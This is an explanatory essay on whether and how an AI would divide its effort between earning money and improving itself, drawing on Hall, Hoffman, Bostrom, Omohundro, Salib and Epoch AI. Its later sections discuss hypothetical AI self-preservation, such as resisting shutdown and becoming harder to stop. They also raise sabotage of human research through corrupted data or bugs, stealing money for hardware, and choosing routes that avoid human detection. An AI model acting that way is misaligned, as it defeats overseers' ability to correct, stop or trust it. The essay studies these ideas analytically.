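The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall argued at a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence that a single human-level AI should take a job. He repeated the argument in *Singularity, part 3*, a Foresight Institute post dated 17 February 2009. His numbers therefore reflect the AI field and computer market of that time.

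Hall put the number of people working on AI and related parts of cognitive science at 30,000. He assumed that together they improved their models of intelligence as fast as chips improved under Moore's law, which he took to be about 60% a year. Dividing 0.6 by 30,000 gives each person a productivity coefficient of 0.00002. An AI as productive as one human researcher would make itself 0.002% better each year and take about 35,000 years to double its ability. One as productive as a thousand researchers would improve by 2% a year.

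The same AI could work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. Its ability would then grow at the pace of the whole computer industry. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, expected hardware of the same price to run the same software 1,000 times as fast after ten years.

By Hall's reasoning, the AI should switch to self-improvement only when its own work would improve it as fast as Moore's law does. With his coefficient, this requires the labour of 30,000 human equivalents. The threshold rises to 300,000 if the AI can spare only a tenth of its effort, which Hall thought was a realistic profit margin to reinvest. An AI accountant whose hardware improved by 60% a year would need roughly two decades to reach even the smaller figure.

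By then the threshold would have risen. Once human-level AI was cheap, other people would also use it to work on AI and chips, and the field would grow as fast as the AI accountant. The AI might learn to make better chips, but so would Intel, and buying from Intel would still be the better deal. Hall thought this would hold even if the AI reinvested everything it earned and the industry needed only 300 researchers to keep up its pace.

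The argument works because buyers share the cost of research. Thousands of people may have worked on a chip, but each customer pays only a tiny part of their wages. By the same reasoning, an AI that is good at designing chips should sell its designs and buy its software from someone else.

Buying is an even better deal for an outsider today. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But much of that fall comes from research inside AI companies. If every AI worked as an accountant instead of doing research, there would be little new to buy. Hall's advice therefore suits an AI that is small compared with its field, but not the field as a whole.

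### Dividing effort between wages and software

Hall's AI can buy everything it needs. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman considered an AI that can buy hardware but must write its own algorithms, because the leading projects keep theirs secret.

Hoffman was responding to the idea that a self-improving AI would leave all its rivals behind. He pointed out that this requires self-improvement to be the fastest route to a better AI, not just a fast one. If an AI can improve faster by trading, it depends on what other companies make and sell, so its progress is tied to the pace of the wider economy.

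In Hoffman's model, intelligence rises with S^p × H^q, where S is software, H is hardware, and p and q measure how much each contributes. (Hoffman uses different letters.) The AI can spend its time improving S or earning wages to buy H. It should spend a share p/(p + q) of its time on software, so if software and hardware contribute equally, it should spend half its time working for money. This share doesn't depend on the price of hardware; if chips become cheaper, the same working time buys more of them. Hoffman extends this result to prices that keep falling, but his derivation holds the price fixed over each short step, so the rule is only approximate in that case. It works best when the AI improves much faster than prices fall.

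Suppose p and q are both one half. The system starts with one unit of software and one of hardware. If it put all its effort into either one, it would at first add one unit a year. The table shows its intelligence, which also starts at 1.

| Share of effort on its own software | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.9 | 27 |
| Half | 2.7 | 12 | 148 |

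A system that works only on its software improves linearly, because its hardware stays the same. If it spends even a tenth of its time on paid work to buy hardware, its growth becomes exponential. The share of effort therefore affects the type of growth as well as its speed, whereas in the simple model of software research it affected only the speed.

The contrast is this sharp because better software alone can't sustain growth when p is one half. If p were above 1, growth would accelerate even on fixed hardware, so the AI could neglect paid work without stalling.

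### When earning first is faster

Hoffman's AI earns money all the time. Another possibility is to earn for a while, buy hardware once, and then do nothing but research.

In a comment on Hall's post, Yudkowsky referred readers to his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which distinguishes a single improvement from repeated reinvestment. A program that speeds itself up once is like an investor who buys one bond. By contrast, an investor who owns bonds paying 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest increases their holding by 4% a year. Earning money once to buy hardware is like buying the single bond, but it can still make an explosion happen sooner.

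Let K be the number of years to an explosion at full research effort. Suppose the system first spends τ (tau) years earning, and the hardware it buys multiplies the later pace of research by m. The explosion then comes after τ + K/m years, so earning first is faster when:

> τ < K(1 − 1/m)

If an AI spends six months earning money for hardware that then doubles its pace of self-improvement, an intelligence explosion that was two years away arrives in 1.5 years. One that was half a year away arrives in 0.75 years, a delay of three months. The break-even point is an explosion one year away. Six months of earning can't help a system that would have finished within six months, however much hardware the money buys.

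The multiplier m applies to the pace of research, which may grow by a smaller factor than the number of chips. With λ = 0.5, as in the earlier examples, doubling the chips makes research only 41% faster. The system that is two years away then finishes in 1.91 years, about a month sooner. It would need four times the chips to double its pace. The gain would be larger if the new chips also relieved a shortage of experiments.

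Doing some research before earning can bring the explosion even sooner, because a better AI can earn more. In the two-year example (λ = 0.5, β = 0.4), four months of research makes software about six times as efficient. If earnings rise in proportion, the AI can earn in one month what would have taken six months at the start. When that money doubles the pace of research, the explosion comes after 15 months, compared with 18 if the AI earns first and 24 if it never earns. At today's pace, the same equation gives about nine years, and software improves so slowly that the explosion comes soonest if the AI starts earning after about a month.

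### Copies and investors

Hall's calculation changes when an AI developer runs many copies of its model, because every copy can use an improvement that one copy finds. With Hall's coefficient, a year of research by one copy makes all of them 0.002% more productive. If the developer runs 50,000 copies, this adds the work of one extra copy in every later year, so within a year it makes up for the time spent on research. With a million copies, it adds the work of 20 extra copies a year.

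Hall did consider one case with copies, which he called fanciful. All 30,000 researchers resign, 30,000 AIs replace them, and the researchers' salaries pay for the servers. Cheaper hardware and better software each add growth at the rate of Moore's law, so the AI workforce more than triples every year and is equivalent to about 5 billion people after a decade. Hall considered this an upper bound.

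It is an upper bound only because he fixed both growth rates in advance. If 5 billion researchers each contributed the 0.00002 that he assigned to a human, progress would be far faster than tripling each year. The growth rate would stay constant only if the returns to research, r, were exactly 1.

A company with many copies of an AI can also earn money and do research at the same time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* considers an AI that can do a knowledge worker's job on a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. The chip might bring in $20 to $200 an hour. At the low end, one chip serving customers would cover the running costs of ten chips, including itself, so the company could keep 90% of its chips on research. These margins would probably shrink as more AIs competed for the same work and more companies competed for chips.

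80,000 Hours thinks the evidence is stronger for this loop than for the software loop. With twice the computing power, a company can run twice as many AI workers and also train better ones, so its revenue could more than double.

Investors can remove the need to earn first. The table returns to the example in which new hardware doubles the pace of research.

| | Explosion two years away | Explosion half a year away |
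|---|---|---|
| Research only | 2 years | 0.5 years |
| Earn for six months, then do research | 1.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Borrow, and do research for six months until the chips arrive | 1.25 years | 0.5 years |
| Borrow, and get the chips at once | 1 year | 0.25 years |

In Hall's scenario, the AI needs a job because nobody will lend it money. An AI that can borrow doesn't have to stop its research, so borrowing is never slower than doing research alone, leaving aside the cost of the loan. In Hoffman's model, outside money can buy hardware but not secret algorithms, so the AI should move its own labour to software as investors pay for more of the hardware. If software and hardware contribute equally, the AI should stop doing paid work altogether once investors supply half of the total resources.

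A company that borrows still has to persuade lenders that it will earn enough to repay them, so some of its AIs will probably have to serve customers. But they can do this after the chips arrive, when the company has more AIs to share the work.

### Investment that follows returns

How much investors will lend depends on what they expect to get back. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, models that investment decision for the whole world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner chooses the shares that give people the most valuable consumption over time, whereas Davidson and colleagues held each sector's share of resources fixed. The planner also splits computing power between training AI and running it. More investment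 lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output and pays for further investment.

In Epoch AI's 2025 summary of the first results from *GATE*, the planner spends first and earns later, the reverse of Hall's order. Investment in computing power can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. The planner invests most of this money before AI produces much of value, because it expects large returns once AI can do most jobs. During automation, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year.

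Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that the figure is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated labour could capture much of it. The figure fell to about 15% when they assumed that companies keep only part of the benefit of their research and that investors see an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.

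Actual investment was far lower than in the GATE model, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They also think the model's default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says the outputs depend on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch's own forecasts. GATE is therefore better evidence about the order of spending and earning than about the amounts.

Buying hardware is easier for one AI than for all of them together. A single AI accountant can buy chips at the market price, but in the GATE model the price rises steeply when the whole world tries to expand its stock quickly. With the default settings, adding a tenth to the world's chips in a year raises the price per chip by about a third. Adding half raises it to nearly four times the normal price, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times.

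Hardware in the model also wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year, while a better algorithm lasts. After two years, little more than half of a hardware purchase is left.

Even so, the planner can't put everything into research. At the default settings, doubling the research budget for either software or hardware speeds up progress by only about 10%.

AI doesn't do research in GATE. Research depends on funding from the whole economy, so the model can't be used to test whether earning money is a faster route than self-improvement. Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the entire economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. The model's assumptions therefore rule out a rapid explosion inside one company. The model also has a single planner instead of competing companies, so it can't show whether fear of a rival would lead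 a company to invest sooner or to keep more of its AIs on research.

### Would most of the value come from ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI is worth most in ordinary jobs. If they are right, AI's owners have good reason to put most of its effort into those jobs.

The argument that ordinary work is more likely to pay than research rests mainly on the small part research has played in economic growth. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research about the same, together roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. The country spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, and about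 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. A company also captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries, which lowers its return from research.

Erdil and Barnett add that research jobs are hard to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require only abstract reasoning. Just one of those six was among the five most important. The rest of the job includes preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and running long projects with other people. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

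The growth figures are good evidence about which work earns the most money, but weaker evidence about what would speed up AI. They come from an economy in which people do the research, so extra output didn't automatically supply more researchers the way it would if AI did the research. A field can also be a small part of the economy and still improve very quickly, as computer chips did.

The best reply to the point about jobs is that AI research is unusually easy to automate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them could be worthwhile even if the AI were expensive to run. Their work allows trial and error, so an AI that is often wrong can still be useful if it sometimes has a very good idea. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and AI companies have detailed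 records of how their own researchers do it. Erdil and Barnett's example of medical scientists is a poor guide because AI researchers don't handle tissue or toxic materials. However, AI researchers do need to manage long projects, which remains a real obstacle to automating their work.

The post also points out that Erdil and Barnett leave out the loop in which AI improves chip technology. It argues that governments may care more about research on AI, chips and weapons than its share of economic growth would suggest, because such research adds more to national power.

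Developers may also train AI for research before other jobs. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that they will concentrate on skills that speed up AI research, because those gains compound. For a year or two, the models they sell would be much worse at unrelated work than they could be. A company that did this would give up some revenue for faster research. That makes sense if software progress is fast enough to repay the loss, or if investors will cover it.

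Ordinary work and research can also reinforce each other. In their review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek write that AI in production lets capital "self-replicate" and AI in research lets it "self-improve". They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. Davidson and colleagues also include a term for production, alongside those for research, in their condition for an explosion.

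Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast software can improve without new hardware. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One expects better algorithms to produce an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots following later. The other expects chips and robots to be the main drivers of growth that accelerates over 5 to 20 years. If the first camp is right, six months spent earning enough money to double the pace of research would delay the explosion or at best leave its date unchanged. If the explosion is ten years away, the same six months would bring it forward by four and a half years.

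## Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Hall and Hoffman assumed that an AI would want to become more capable, and asked only how it could do so fastest. An AI that set its own priorities might prefer other work. Many writers have expected it to choose self-improvement, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. How much effort it would put into self-improvement depends on how much that effort would improve it and how long it would have to use the improvement.

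### Why almost any goal might lead there

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to improve themselves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument a more general form. It has four premises:

1. The AI has a goal and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. For most goals, more intelligence and more resources make success likelier.
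3. The AI is intelligent enough to see this.
4. The gain is worth the effort it costs.

If all four hold, the AI will work on improving itself and acquiring resources, even if nobody gave it either as a goal.

The first premise allows almost any goal, including counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A more efficient algorithm would improve every game it played afterwards, so the robot has a strong reason to look for one.

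Resources are almost as widely useful. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about what happens in one small region of space. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers to plan for the region and defences to protect it. The third premise is fairly safe to assume, since an AI able to do advanced research on AI could probably follow this reasoning.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Bostrom himself points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that the drawbacks of intelligence can outweigh its benefits. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an AI to value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence.

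Omohundro's claim is also conditional, because he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". But he doubts that designers could counteract the drive to self-improve. An AI with a built-in aversion to changing its own code, for instance, might build a second AI to do the work.

### Investing or consuming

A standard problem in economics quantifies the fourth premise. Calogero's university lecture notes, *Notes on Optimal Control Theory* (2020), describe a factory that can either sell its output or reinvest it to expand. The owner wants to maximize total sales by a fixed date. For an AI, sales correspond to work on its final goal, and reinvestment corresponds to self-improvement.

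Let x be the amount of work the AI can do in a year, starting at 1. As before, θ is the share of effort that goes into self-improvement. If g is the growth rate at full effort and T is the number of years the AI cares about, its problem is:

> choose θ to maximise the total of (1 − θ)·x over T years, where dx/dt = g·θ·x

Suppose s years remain. A unit of work on the goal counts as one unit. The same unit of work put into self-improvement raises yearly output by g for the rest of the period, which adds up to g × s units. Investing is therefore better as long as s is greater than 1/g. The best plan puts everything into self-improvement until 1/g years before the end, then puts everything into the goal. If T is shorter than 1/g, the AI never starts. (Calogero solves the case g = 1, and the others follow from changing the unit of time.)

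| Growth rate per year (g) | Horizon in years (T) | Years of self-improvement | Total output, compared with never investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 810 times |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 11 times |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 1.4 times |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | the same |
| 0.05 | 100 | 80 | 11 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | the same |

The share of the period that an AI gives to self-improvement depends only on the product of g and T, so an AI with low returns and a long horizon can choose the same share as one with high returns and a short horizon. The share is 80% in both the second and fifth rows, for example. If g is 0.002% a year, as Hall expected for a single AI, self-improvement is worth starting only with a horizon longer than 50,000 years.

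This complicates the claim that an early division of effort sets the speed of an intelligence explosion. Suppose two AIs have the same goal and a ten-year horizon, but one has g = 1 and the other has g = 0.05. The first improves itself for nine years and becomes about 8,100 times as capable. The second never starts, so its capability doesn't change. The first AI's higher returns explain both its early commitment to self-improvement and most of its growth, though an observer might credit the difference in capability to the commitment. If the second AI had also spent nine years on self-improvement, it would have become only 57% more capable.

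The choice of θ still has some independent effect, because the AI acts on what it believes about g. If the true value is 1 and the AI believes it is 0.05, it never starts improving itself and gives up more than 99% of its possible output. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because researchers' estimates of the returns to software research differ widely. The horizon also depends on the AI's goals, so two AIs with equal returns could have very different horizons.

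### How sharp the switch is

The sudden switch from all self-improvement to none depends on research running perfectly in parallel (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5, as in most of the earlier examples, the growth rate is g × θ^0.5, and the first few researchers achieve far more per head than the rest, so the AI always does some self-improvement. It works on nothing else until 1.57/g years before the end, then reduces the share gradually, following θ = tan²(g × s/2), where s is the number of years left and the angle is in radians.

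The AI with g = 1 and a ten-year horizon would therefore spend all its effort on self-improvement for the first 8.4 years, then reduce that share, reaching 30% when one year remains. The AI with g = 0.05 starts at 6.5% and tapers to zero, which raises its total output by about 2%. So an AI with poor returns would still do a little research on itself, but far too little for an intelligence explosion.

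If the returns to research, r, are above 1, g rises as the AI improves, and it makes sense to stop research only very late. In the two-year example, software starts growing at a rate of 5 a year, so 1/g is initially about ten weeks. An AI with a one-year horizon that switches once from research to its goal should switch when only about six weeks remain, because growth has sped up by then.

Calogero's notes also cover an economy in which one sector makes investment goods and the other makes consumption goods. This model fits an AI whose research skills are no use for its final goal, so it must eventually build separate capacity for that work. It should then stop expanding its research capacity 2/g years before the end instead of 1/g. With g = 1 and ten years to go, it would stop after eight years.

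### A successor with different goals

In these calculations, the improved AI always wants what the original wanted. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI could not be sure of this. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI building a more capable successor would have the same reason to worry. Salib treats words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors, since the argument requires only that the AI act as if it had goals.

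He considers several ways an AI might try to keep its successor loyal. It could copy its own objective into the new system, but if the objective rewards each AI for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor will compete with it for steel. It could give both systems a single shared objective, but training often produces goals that only resemble the objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, and the AI learned to collect all of them. It kept collecting them all in a new setting where half the keys were useless.

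An AI that had learned to value bending metal into paper clips might produce a successor that valued casting them instead. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of parameters and transfer them, which people don't know how to do either. Salib thinks an AI that modified itself instead of building a separate system would run the same risk, because the altered AI would want to keep its new goals.

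Omohundro had noticed this danger and called self-modification a sensitive action, because a small change in goals could make an AI behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. In one example, an AI that loves books acquires the goal of burning them. He concluded that AIs would study themselves carefully and then modify themselves, whereas Salib concludes that they would wait.

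The investment problem shows when an AI does better to wait than to improve itself. Take g = 1 and a ten-year horizon again, but suppose that each year of self-improvement carries a 39% chance of changing the AI's goals, after which nothing it produces counts. An AI that maximises its average output should still improve itself for eight years. Its goals have only a 2% chance of lasting that long, but it produces about 6,000 units of output if they do. Its average output is therefore 109 units, compared with 10 if it never improves itself. It would choose not to improve itself only if the risk were above about 59% a year.

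Few people would accept a 98% chance of losing everything on those terms, and an AI need not either. An AI would refuse if it wanted to be fairly sure of some modest result, or if it expected a changed successor to work against it. Salib's objection is therefore strong for cautious AIs but much weaker for the AI with unbounded goals that Bostrom had in mind.

The objection may also affect which kind of improvement an AI chooses. Salib considers faster hardware relatively low-risk because the AI can run the same model on it, although thinking much faster might still change its priorities. Making exact copies also avoids retraining, but copies with self-centred goals would compete, and large groups often act in ways that no member intended. Some software work should be equally safe, such as writing a faster program to run an unchanged model. An AI worried that its goals would change might therefore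 avoid new architectures and training runs, and work instead on efficiency and on getting more chips, either by earning money to buy them or by helping to make them.

### Would progress stop at the human level?

Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any influence over it. His reasoning depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities. Understanding the danger of self-improvement seems easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving AI beyond the state of the art is harder, because few people can do it. Making a more capable AI share its creator's goals, known as alignment, is hardest, because nobody has managed it. An AI that acquired them in that order would already understand the danger when it learned how to improve itself, but would not yet know how to do so safely.

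If an AI became able to solve alignment before it could improve itself, it could then improve itself to the limit without pausing. Salib thinks this order is unlikely, because alignment would have to be easier than improving AI, and people would then probably solve it soon themselves. Alignment is plausibly the harder problem, but his argument assumes that abilities arrive roughly in order of difficulty. An AI might also find a limited kind of alignment easier, such as checking that one small edit to its code doesn't change its goals.

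During a plateau, the AI would probably work on alignment, which would prepare for later self-improvement. As in the simple growth model, such a pause would only delay the explosion. The plateau also requires the AI to control whether a successor is trained. At present, companies decide this, and an AI's preference alone would not stop them.

There is a little evidence that current models can reason about what training does to their successors. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 does this, though only occasionally. This is close to the understanding that Salib's argument requires, but the model was reasoning about the effects of training, not choosing between self-improvement and other work. Such reasoning also doesn't reveal a model's ultimate goals.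 OpenAI makes a similar point about models that try to please their grader, which may value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim.

### Small goals and short horizons

An AI with a limited task might not need an intelligence explosion. Suppose it wants to finish a fixed job as soon as possible and can improve itself at g = 1. If the job would take nine months at its present ability, it should start the job immediately. If the job would take ten years, it should spend 2.3 years becoming ten times as capable, then finish the job in one more year. For a job of 1,000 years, it should spend 6.9 years becoming a thousand times as capable. The AI should stop improving itself once the remaining work would take 1/g years, so a bounded goal limits how capable it needs to become.

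Bostrom replies that even a small goal can lead an AI to seek unlimited resources. An AI that has to make 32 paper clips could finish them, then keep checking that there are 32 and acquiring equipment for better tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI has no other goal to pursue. The argument holds only if further checking doesn't require the AI to give up anything it cares about. A deadline would also end the checking, because no check made after the deadline can affect whether the AI met its goal in time.

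Short horizons have a stronger effect. An AI that cares only about the next hour of work for a customer should improve itself first only if g is above about 8,800 a year, and g starts at only 5 even in the two-year example. But the horizon depends on the AI's goal, and may be much longer than the AI expects to keep running. For example, a model that its developer will retire in six months could still care about what happens in 50 years. Bostrom notes that software can easily move between machines or copy itself exactly, so the survival of its goals may matter more to it than the survival of any particular copy.

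Some AIs might have no end date but value results less the later they come. If an AI discounts future output at a rate δ per year, self-improvement is worthwhile only when its growth rate g is greater than δ. With a discount rate of 10%, an AI that could grow by 5% a year would work on its goal from the start. If it could grow by 20% a year, it would keep improving itself forever, because in the equations it always gains by delaying its goal a little longer. In reality, its returns would fall as it approached physical limits, and it would eventually turn to the goal.

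### Being stopped or overtaken

An AI may also expect someone to switch it off. If the chance of this is the same whatever the AI does, it acts like a discount rate and makes investment less attractive. With g = 1 and a ten-year horizon, a 39% chance of shutdown each year means the AI should stop improving itself 1.4 years before the end, compared with one year if there were no risk of shutdown. If the yearly chance is above about 63%, the AI should never start improving itself.

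The effect reverses if greater ability would protect the AI from shutdown. Omohundro expected even his chess robot to resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. An AI that became harder to stop as it improved would gain more capacity and a longer time horizon, and both would favour further self-improvement.

Self-improvement could also lead people to shut the AI down. Salib points out that people would be more likely to notice and limit an AI if its plans for better hardware involved something as large as a semiconductor factory. An AI would therefore have a reason to prefer improving its software if it worried about discovery, but its hardware if it worried about preserving its goals.

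Rivals can similarly either reduce or increase the time an AI should spend on self-improvement. If a competitor is certain to displace the AI in two years, its ten-year horizon shrinks to two, and with g = 1 it should spend one year on self-improvement instead of nine. If staying ahead would prevent the displacement, the AI should keep improving itself for as long as the race lasts. With g = 0.05, two years of full-time self-improvement would make it about 10% more capable, which would help only in a close race.

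Salib thinks that AIs might avoid such a race by agreeing not to improve themselves. Coordination could be easier because there might be only a few of them at first, and they could show each other their code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. An agreement would be easier to keep if each AI preferred to hold back as long as the others did. But companies would keep building new AIs, and every new one capable of self-improvement would have to join. Salib suggests that the existing AIs might sabotage human research to stop more such AIs from being built, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

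Without such sabotage, an AI that refused to improve itself could still be replaced. Salib notes that companies are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. The AI would then be choosing between a successor it helped design and one it didn't. If the first had a 30% chance of sharing its goals and the second had a 10% chance, an AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have a reason to take part in the research.

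## How starting conditions change the answer

The same decision about effort can determine the speed of one takeoff and barely affect another. Its effect depends on the AI's starting point: how much of its own progress it supplies, what resources are unused, how much of the research it can do, and how close it is to hard limits and to rivals.

### Size relative to the world

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace restates Bostrom's crossover as the point where most of a project's inputs are its own outputs, and uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from reaching it. Google's staff might spend only a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working hours, so making the search engine 10% faster to use would save them 0.05% of their time. Google would then make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last. To reach crossover, it would have to supply nearly everything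 its staff depend on, including meals and transport. Improving all of it by 10% might then make them close to 10% more productive.

Grace also compares two projects that each start at a tenth of the world's size and grow equally fast at first. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other gets most of them from the world. For example, if a project's growth rate is proportional to its inputs and both projects start at 10% a year, the self-supplied project matches the world's size in year 9 and reaches infinity in year 10. The other project matches the world's size, its crossover point, in year 19 and reaches infinity in year 26.

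The second project falls behind because its own growth adds so little to its inputs, not because outside help slows it down. When it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, its inputs rise from 1.1 to 1.2, or 9%, while the inputs of the self-supplied project double. For the same reason, the second project would lose only 9% of its inputs at the start if it stopped working on itself. A small system can therefore follow Hall's advice and do paid work without losing much of its input.

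It is less clear what should count as "the world". Bostrom argued that most of the world's research capacity isn't directed at any particular AI system, so a project could pass crossover while the world as a whole still had far more capacity than the project. Brian Tomasik replied in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) that even a focused project depends on everyone else's work. About 15 people at IBM took four years to build Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but they used tools that millions of others had developed.

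Tomasik also considered an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. It might do the work of 10,000 engineers, but he expected there to be more AI developers than that by then. One such AI would fall short of crossover and would need enough hardware to run many copies of itself to pass that point.

### Spare hardware and unread text

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new system could exploit at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AIs when someone develops the software. If instead the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. Bostrom also described a content overhang, in which an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet and quickly become much more capable.

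In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised an argument about hardware that he and Carl Shulman had presented. If the software for human-level AI is easy to develop, the AI will come early, and its developers will probably be using nearly all the hardware they can afford. They won't be able to run extra copies, so an explosion can at first go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If the software is hard to develop, hardware will keep improving while researchers work on it. There will then be enough hardware to run many copies of the first human-level AI at once, and the explosion will be sudden. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, describes an extreme version in which AIs soon outnumber people.

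With a large overhang, the best first step is to get hold of the spare machines. In the growth equation with λ = 0.5, having fifty times as many chips makes research about seven times as fast, so an explosion that was two years away comes in about three and a half months. Tomasik reached the opposite conclusion using the same factor of 50, which was his guess at the most an arms race might multiply funding. He wrote that if there was one human-level AI before, there would now be 50. Both calculations can be right, because 50 AIs would make little difference among thousands of human researchers, while a fiftyfold increase matters a great deal to a system that already does all its own research.

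Grace doubted that such a stock of resources would still be available. An AI would presumably have read most of the internet while learning to read, before it reached human level. Developers who could improve a weak AI cheaply by adding hardware would already have done so. An overhang also gives only a one-off gain, so it can't sustain an explosion.

One commenter on her post replied that earlier systems might have been unable to read, and so unable to use the text. The commenter acknowledged that this reply needs an explanation for why reading would arrive so suddenly. Tomasik thought it would not, because an AI that reads like a ten-year-old would probably come after one that reads like a six-year-old, and the earlier one would already have gone through the internet. The commenter also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for hardware that its developers could never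 afford. That might make a large difference to a project in someone's basement, but not to one with a government's budget.

Another commenter pointed out that an overhang can matter even after developers have used it up. Suppose an AI already has far more knowledge and speed than any person and falls short only in the quality of its reasoning. When its reasoning reaches human level, the AI as a whole will be well above human level.

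Grace has largely proved right about text. Developers trained language models on much of the public web years before those models could do useful AI research. An AI company's main hardware reserve today is the chips it uses for other work. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory gives half its computing power to research on more capable models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Moving the customers' share to capabilities research would speed up that research by 38%, a useful gain but far smaller than a fiftyfold overhang would give.

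### The gap between partial and full automation

A takeoff also takes longer if AI has further to go before it can do all the work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured this distance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations could make the necessary changes profitably and within a year. He guessed that training the AI at the end would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the AI at the start, but thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible.

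The length of the takeoff is roughly this distance divided by the speed at which developers cross it. That speed is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half a power of ten a year without any help from AI. At that speed, developers would take two years to cross a distance of one power of ten, eight years to cross four, and 16 years to cross eight.

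His full simulation also let AI speed up research and economic growth as it took over more tasks. With his best guesses for the inputs, the takeoff lasted about five years. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

The best use of effort depends on the size of the gap. If full automation is fairly easy to reach, the largest training run will still be using a small fraction of the world's chips when the takeoff begins. Developers could then cross most of a narrow gap by moving more chips into that run, before research on better algorithms produced results. Research matters much more when the gap is wide, because using ten times as many chips would close a gap of one order of magnitude but only an eighth of a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

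Davidson's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. His median date for full automation was 2043, and he assumed software efficiency doubled about once a year, while newer estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year. *GATE* kept the idea of effective compute, but in its model the planner's choices determine how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson's later simulation with Houlden leaves out the gap because it starts after AI has taken over the research.

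Tadepalli replaced the gap with a rate that researchers can measure. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used data on how long such tasks take people to estimate that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

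At that rate, AI would go from doing 20% of AI research to doing 99% in about 21 months if computing power keeps growing as it has. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, so on a fixed stock of chips the same progress would take nearly four years. The estimate that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work is also uncertain. At the low end of his range, 30%, the progress would take more than four years instead of 21 months.

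His model also implies that an AI's starting ability determines which kind of software work is most useful. If AI can do 20% of the research tasks, even an unlimited number of copies can raise research output only 1.8-fold, because people still have to do the rest. At 50% of the tasks the maximum is about sixfold, and at 90% it is about 370-fold. A weak research AI should therefore work on extending the range of tasks it can do. Reducing the compute each copy needs, so that the same chips can run more copies, becomes worthwhile once the AI can do most of the work.

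### Distance from the limits

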